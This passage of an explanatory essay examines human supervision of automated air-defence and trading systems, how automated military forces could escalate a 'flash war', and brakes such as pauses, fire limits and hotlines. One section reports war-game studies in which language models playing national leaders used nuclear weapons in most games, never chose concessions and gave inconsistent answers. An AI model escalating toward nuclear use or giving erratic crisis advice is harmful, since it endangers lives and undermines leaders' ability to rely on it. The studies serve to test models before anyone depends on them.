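Airport security services use planted cases to deal with this problem. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then reveals that they were fictitious after the screener responds. Screeners therefore see threats more often and find out at once whether they missed one. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced misses once targets became rare again. That supports the method for visual searches, but does not show how well it would work for a crew assessing moving tracks.

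Planted cases would also provide data on an operator's performance, which a quiet watch does not. If an operator catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 75 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent.

Planting test cases has two risks in air defence. If a planted missile appeared on a console connected to live launchers, a crew might fire at it and hit something real, so planted cases should appear on a separate training feed or be unable to trigger a launch. Operators may also start to assume that every odd track is a test. In the earlier example of a program that makes a mistake about every 14 hours, planting an error every half hour would mean about 28 tests for each real mistake. Operators should therefore have to respond before learning whether a case was real.

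### Shifts, crews and the right to object

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display suggests that operators should swap seats often. Half-hour turns would mean seven handovers in a four-hour watch. The incoming operator needs time to learn what is happening, so the two operators should overlap at each handover. A five-minute overlap would add 35 minutes of staff time per watch. Operators should not swap during an attack.

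Operators can swap seats within a crew that stays together for months. Staying together gives them time to learn how their colleagues speak and what each of them knows. The Gettysburg had spent little time with its carrier group before it fired on the group's jets, although several other failures also contributed to the incident.

Hawley pointed to what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight-deck crews of aircraft carriers. They perform well in dangerous and unpredictable conditions partly because their people keep looking for small errors, to catch them before they grow. He did not think Patriot units met that standard. He also noted that some high-reliability organisations had to build their own culture, often in conflict with that of the larger organisation they belonged to.

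A duty to challenge could help if the challenger has different information. Someone who follows the flight schedule or listens to air controllers might know that a jet is returning, while a second person reading the same missile label probably would not. A ten-word objection takes about four seconds to say at an ordinary speed, so one short exchange could fit into 14 seconds but not into 3.5.

Barton and Chuprevich (2022), in *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate*, suggest that software could play part of this role. They reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown and another in which US fighters destroyed two US Army helicopters over Iraq. They propose AI that checks identifications and helps manage the team's communication. Their diagrams show where such help might have interrupted the sequence of errors, but they do not test whether a crew under attack would listen to it.

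Staff also need the authority to stop a system and protection from punishment if stopping it proves to be a reasonable mistake. A firm may calculate that it should stop a program when there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault, but a technician who expects a reprimand for a needless stop will wait for more evidence. The firm should judge the decision by what the technician knew at the time. In air defence, holding fire can be as deadly as firing, so this protection should apply more readily to a reasoned objection to one target than to a decision to shut down the whole defence.

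### One air defence crew and one trading-risk desk

The same measures would work differently for a ship's crew facing a fast missile than for a trading firm's risk desk facing a runaway program. These are possible applications that no one has tested together.

| Measure | Air defence crew | Trading-risk desk | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual periods | Identify routine air traffic by hand on quiet watches | Rebuild one position from the trade records | Minutes, before trouble starts |
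| Prepared play | "Defend east" | "Cancel all orders and block new ones" | Seconds to call, hours to write |
| Display of conflicting evidence | Altitude trend and IFF faults beside the label | Expected position beside the actual one | Seconds |
| Question before advice | "Climbing or descending?" | "What do you think caused this?" | About 2 seconds for the crew, a minute for the desk |
| Challenge from someone else | One short warning from the person following friendly flights | A call to the trader who owns the program | About 4 seconds for the crew, minutes for the desk |
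| Planted cases | A mislabelled jet on a training feed | A simulated runaway program on a copy of the screen | Minutes, during quiet periods |

If the crew has 14 seconds to deal with one missile, it might spend three seconds noticing the track, two judging whether it is climbing, four comparing the display with the label and four hearing an objection. That leaves one second to launch. If the crew hesitated at all, it would have to skip a step, so it would need to practise which one to skip. With four missiles at once, it would have to rely on a play it had already called and on limits set beforehand.

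The trading desk has more time, but using it can be expensive. At Knight's average rate of loss, a one-minute discussion costs about $10 million. The desk would do better to use its prepared stop first and ask what caused the problem afterwards, unless stopping is more dangerous than continuing. The question and the phone call then help with the decision to restart, which need not be made within seconds.

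The trading desk might also benefit more from the display. At Citigroup, the person who found the mistake knew what the position should have been, while the monitors saw only a flood of alerts. A screen comparing positions with traders' stated intentions would give the monitors some of that knowledge, though a trader could still mislead them by entering the wrong intention.

### Is reliable supervision too much to ask?

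Hawley calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. People are poor at staying alert when nothing happens, and without a broad picture of the situation they cannot tell when to intervene. But the automation is too unreliable to work without them. Hawley also says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job.

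One reply is that supervisors have sometimes rejected serious false alarms. Barton and Chuprevich recount how NATO operators in 1960 worked out that an apparent Soviet missile attack was the rising moon. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning of American launches, which turned out to be caused by sunlight reflected from clouds. In both cases, people used their knowledge of the system's limits and of events outside it. But these famous successes are little evidence of how often supervisors succeed, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to decide.

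High-reliability organisations are another possible model, since they show that people can keep up high standards in dangerous work for years. But air traffic controllers and flight-deck crews spend much of their time actively doing the job, so their record is better evidence for giving operators real work than for asking them to watch a nearly autonomous weapon.

Unreliable supervision can still be useful, as long as designers do not overestimate it. If operators catch half of the software's dangerous mistakes, they prevent half of the accidents it would otherwise cause. But if the designers assumed that operators would catch 99 per cent, the system will cause 50 times as many accidents as they expected. If tests had revealed the true figure, the designers could have improved the software, tightened the limits on when it may fire or decided not to field it.

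Those tests need to use the time limit of the real job. An operator who catches 80 per cent of planted errors when given a minute might catch almost none when given 3.5 seconds. In that case, the approval step adds delay and makes the operator look responsible for a decision that the software made. The operator's time would be better spent checking where the friendly aircraft are before the attack.

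## Could automated forces escalate like a market crash, and could anything halt them?

Automated forces could turn one false alarm into a heavy exchange of fire within seconds. Escalating from there to war would usually take hours or days, because missiles and troops have to travel and leaders have to decide what to do next. No outside authority could halt both sides, so the most promising ways to stop the escalation are those that work even if only one side uses them.

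A flash war is a feared scenario in which opposing automated military systems escalate a conflict rapidly by reacting to each other. The name comes from flash crashes in markets.

### The argument, premise by premise

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the danger in a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, had already set it out in more detail. The argument has four premises:

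1. Rival systems react to each other. In a crisis, drone swarms close together would have to answer signs of an attack within a split second or risk destruction.
2. Nobody can test their joint behaviour beforehand, because neither side knows the other's software.
3. The systems act before leaders understand what is happening.
4. Nobody can reverse the harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contrasts the market's quick recovery in 2010 with the possible catastrophe of a flash war.

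If all four are true, sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket flame could start a war that neither government chose.

A harmless case from 2011 supports the first two premises. Two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. According to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, one program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The real book reached about that price. Altmann and Sauer note that the rise took weeks and ended when a seller stepped in. The sellers had plenty of time to stop it, but each had written a rule without knowing the other's.

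Armed forces can test their own automated systems, but not an adversary's. Scharre watched a trial at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which ten drones fought ten others. Trials like that can improve tactics, but they cannot show how a foreign swarm would respond.

### A worked example: two border defences

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another. Suppose two countries each have 300 rockets under automatic control, 10 km apart. Whenever one side launches a rocket, the other side's system fires two at the launcher, because one might miss, and does so immediately, because the launcher might move. Each system takes two seconds to detect a launch and respond, and a rocket takes 20 seconds to arrive.

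A fault in Country A's system then launches one rocket.

| Seconds after the fault | Who fires | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 |
| 4 | A | 4 |
| 6 | B | 8 |
| 8 | A | 16 |
| 10 | B | 32 |
| 12 | A | 64 |
| 14 | B | 128 |
| 16 | A | 215 (all it has left) |
| 18 | B | 130 (all it has left) |

Both countries have fired everything within 18 seconds, two seconds before the first rocket lands. An officer who waited to see whether that rocket did any damage would be too late to stop any of the launches.

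Small changes to the rule greatly change how long the firing lasts. If each system answered with one rocket instead of two, firing the same 600 rockets would take about 20 minutes, long enough for officers to telephone someone. If each system fired two but waited for incoming rockets to land, the firing would last a little over three minutes.

The exchange dies out by itself if each rocket draws fewer than one in reply on average. For an average of *r* replies, with *r* below 1, the expected total is

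rockets fired = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose each rocket triggers an average of *r* more in response. A single launch then leads to an average total of 2 rockets, including the first, if *r* is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, little except running out of rockets would end the exchange. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash had a similar tipping point.

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that both systems treat every launch as hostile and fire at launchers as well as incoming rockets.

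### How far does the comparison with markets hold?

| | Markets | Opposing forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop everyone | The stock exchange | Nobody |
| Rules | Members accept a common rulebook | Each side keeps its own rules secret |
| Undoing a mistake | Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can bring back the dead |
| Data for testing | Millions of orders every trading day | A few real engagements, perhaps against a different enemy |
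| Travel time | Microseconds to milliseconds for an order | Seconds to half an hour for a missile |
| Supply | A program can trade all day | Weapons run out |
| Command | One program can trade in several markets | A border battery cannot send the bombers |

The most serious difference is that war has no common authority. In 2010 the Chicago exchange paused trading for everyone, including firms that would have preferred to continue. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that "there is no referee to call time-out in war."

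Travel time, supply and separate chains of command make a flash war less likely than the comparison with a market crash suggests. In the same talk, Scharre said that a flash war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible", because events would unfold slowly enough for people to begin to react. More recently, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he estimated that a missile exchange might take several hours and a ground invasion at least days.

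Weapons placed very close together are an exception, as the border example shows, but even there the automatic part ends after 18 seconds. The two governments then have to decide whether to send aircraft and troops. They would have time to ask who fired first, but they might still decide badly with hundreds of rockets landing and no idea of the answer.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports no known accidental wars, although some crises and wars have escalated unintentionally. That record is mildly reassuring, but people controlled the forces in nearly all of those cases, so it is weaker evidence about automated forces. Scharre points out that a soldier can follow an order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and he doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences as a soldier would.

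Far fewer physical limits slow escalation in cyberspace. Defense One describes a hypothetical loop in which Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's automated defences trace the intrusion and attack A's networks, and A's defences attack back. As the attacks multiply, they pass preset thresholds that extend the retaliation to new networks. Scharre says Russian cyberattacks have taken down some Ukrainian systems within seconds, and he is more worried about automated weapons in cyberspace than on the ground.

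The cyber loop also requires both countries to automate their counterattacks. Defense One called this technically feasible but extremely challenging, and said it was not US policy.

### How soon could combat outpace human thought?

Some Chinese military academics have written of a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions, according to Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Scharre told 80,000 Hours that something close to this might arrive in 30 or 40 years, though he expects cyber operations to reach that point much sooner. He expects more drones with gradually increasing autonomy in the next 5 to 10 years, and some small swarms in 15 to 20 years.

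These are one expert's rough guesses, and they depend less on AI research than on how quickly armed forces change. Scharre considers adoption the biggest barrier, because purchasing is slow, the tactics are unfamiliar, and pilots and soldiers do not want to give up their roles. Better AI models would not remove those obstacles, but a major war might do so quickly.

### What did a human pause achieve in 1983?

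On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he dismissed the alarm. In Scharre's account, Petrov distrusted the system because it was new, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the radar stations that should have been able to detect the missiles, and they had detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

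The pause helped because Petrov used it to call for evidence from a different kind of sensor. He had time to call because a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to reach its target. The border systems in the example would have fired all their rockets before a call could connect.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Defense One says he chose not to pass on the alert, although his orders required him to. Scharre says Petrov reported a malfunction, as does *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk.

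It is also uncertain how close the world came to war. According to the article, nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. But he was a watch officer, and his superiors would still have had to act on his report. They might have launched, or had the same doubts about five missiles and a new satellite system. The case is good evidence that a person caught a machine's error, but weaker evidence that he alone prevented a war.

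Altmann and Sauer mention other false alarms, including one in which someone accidentally fed training tapes into a warning system. People checked and held back each time. The sample is biased, however, because nobody might have survived a failed check to record it.

Scharre's interviewer suggested that a language model might have done what Petrov did, since such models can reason about the stakes and about how strikes usually begin. Scharre replied that the problem is reliability, because nobody has real data on surprise nuclear attacks to train or test a model on. He would rather ask AI to argue that an alarm is false, so that people know what to check.

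### What war games with language models show

The recent war games with language models test them as leaders or advisers, not as controllers of drones or rockets. They are therefore better evidence about the decisions that might follow a border clash than about the clash itself. Altmann and Sauer also cite war games in which unmanned forces made people more willing to use force, but that is a separate danger from machines reacting to each other.

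Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an action and privately chose an action to take, which could match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew it was an accident.

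| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons at least tactically | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. In one, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning or an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule raised that choice to all-out war. An accident is much more dangerous when a player is already near the top of the escalation ladder, which is a reason for leaders to avoid extreme threats even if they never mean to carry them out.

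In Payne's war games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was a final turn rather than a limit on thinking time, so this is evidence about how models respond to the prospect of losing, not about the effects of rushed decisions. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios.

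Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found models much less willing to use nuclear weapons. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. By varying the country and wording, and asking every question five times, they collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

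Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models cannot explain why its results varied so much. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of individual answers. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average in Payne's study. The rest may come from the format. Payne's models faced an opponent that also escalated, and every game had a winner and a loser, which might discourage concessions.

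The models often gave different answers to the same question, which is the most useful result for anyone considering AI advice in a crisis. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions that Jensen and colleagues asked. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which a commander who asked only once would not see. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

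Simulations like these can reveal a model's tendencies, or show that its advice is unreliable, before anyone depends on it. They cannot show how often a real crisis would escalate, because no real leaders or staff took part and no lives were at stake. Neither study compared its models with people facing the same choices. Payne describes a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but those models were older.

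### Brakes that one side can apply alone

A country could program its forces to wait before retaliating. In the border example, suppose Country B's system waits 60 seconds before firing at a launcher. If one rocket lands and no others follow, B's officers have about 40 seconds to recognize that a lone rocket is unlikely to be the start of a war. B's own software triggers the pause, so B does not need A's agreement.

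The drawback is the damage an enemy can do in those 60 seconds. If A had attacked with all 300 rockets, B might have lost its launchers before it could use them. A pause therefore suits forces that can survive a first attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that nuclear-armed countries have less reason to take risks with automation if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack.

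Limiting automatic return fire also works without the rival's consent. If both countries let their systems fire only four rockets before an officer must approve more, the fault in the example leads to 8 launches instead of 600. If only A has the limit, the total is 12, because B's system fires only in response to A's launches. Four rockets would be a weak response to a deliberate attack, so officers would need to be ready to quickly approve more.

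Neither measure has to restrict automatic fire at incoming rockets. Shooting down a rocket should not trigger the other side's system, as long as its sensors can distinguish an interceptor from an attack. Altmann and Sauer observe that automatic fire at the source of an attack blurs the line between defence and offence. It makes sense to require human approval before a defence fires at launchers, because that starts the loop in the border example.

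### Brakes that need a rival

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a military circuit breaker. Treaties would require all automated systems to include a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If this measure rose too fast, both sides would pause or reduce offensive operations but continue surveillance.

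The proposal acknowledges that nobody has central control of a battlefield, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the circuit breaker. An attacker could also seize a town and then welcome the pause. Even if both sides wanted to stop, their sensors might give conflicting readings of whether the fighting had reached the threshold.

Compliance would be very hard to check. Altmann and Sauer say that autonomy might depend on one checkbox in the software, which a country could change back minutes after an inspection. They suggest that weapons keep secure records of what their operators and sensors did, for investigators to examine after a suspected violation. These records could deter some cheating but would not stop an exchange of fire under way. They also consider an agreement to keep rival swarms apart, but think states would be unwilling to give up so much military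 capability.

A hotline requires less of rival governments, because either one can start a call. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Eighteen seconds is too short for a call, but one could still help in the hours after a border clash, while each government is deciding whether the other acted deliberately. The rival has good reason to answer, since it may not want a war either. It may still doubt a caller who says the attack was an accident, because a government planning a second attack would say the same. The caller would be more credible if it halted its own forces first.

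Agreed rules could prevent some of these incidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum where countries share information about the automated systems they deploy. Scharre's 2018 talk includes an example of where such an agreement might help. China had seized a US underwater drone and later returned it, calling the seizure unauthorised. If both sides had used robots, and the American one had orders to shoot anyone who grabbed it, they might have exchanged fire and there would have been no apology. Each side would have a selfish reason to follow such rules, because they would also protect its own equipment.

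The United States announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Reuters. The two countries also agreed on a wider AI dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Like a hotline, the channel depends on someone recognising an incident and admitting it. A government may hesitate to tell a rival that its weapons have malfunctioned, so an agreed list of events to report would be more useful than a general promise to talk.

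### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all except North Korea and Israel.

A commitment not to automate nuclear launches is meant to apply all the time, so no event has to trigger it. Rivals can't easily check it, because no country will let another inspect its nuclear command system. Scharre thinks the commitment is still worth having because it does not depend on trust. If automating a nuclear launch is a bad idea, a country should refuse to do it whatever its rivals do.

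That reasoning is persuasive for a country whose submarines could survive a surprise attack, but less so for one that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first hour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* names North Korea as a state that might find automation tempting. Payne also cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control over them.

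The commitments also cover the decision to launch more clearly than the warning that leads to it. A president who must approve a launch, but has only an AI system's estimate that an attack is 70 per cent likely, has less evidence to judge by than Petrov had. A more useful pledge would require a second warning from an independent kind of sensor before anyone asks the president to decide. Each country could adopt that rule alone, and its rivals would have good reason to want it to.
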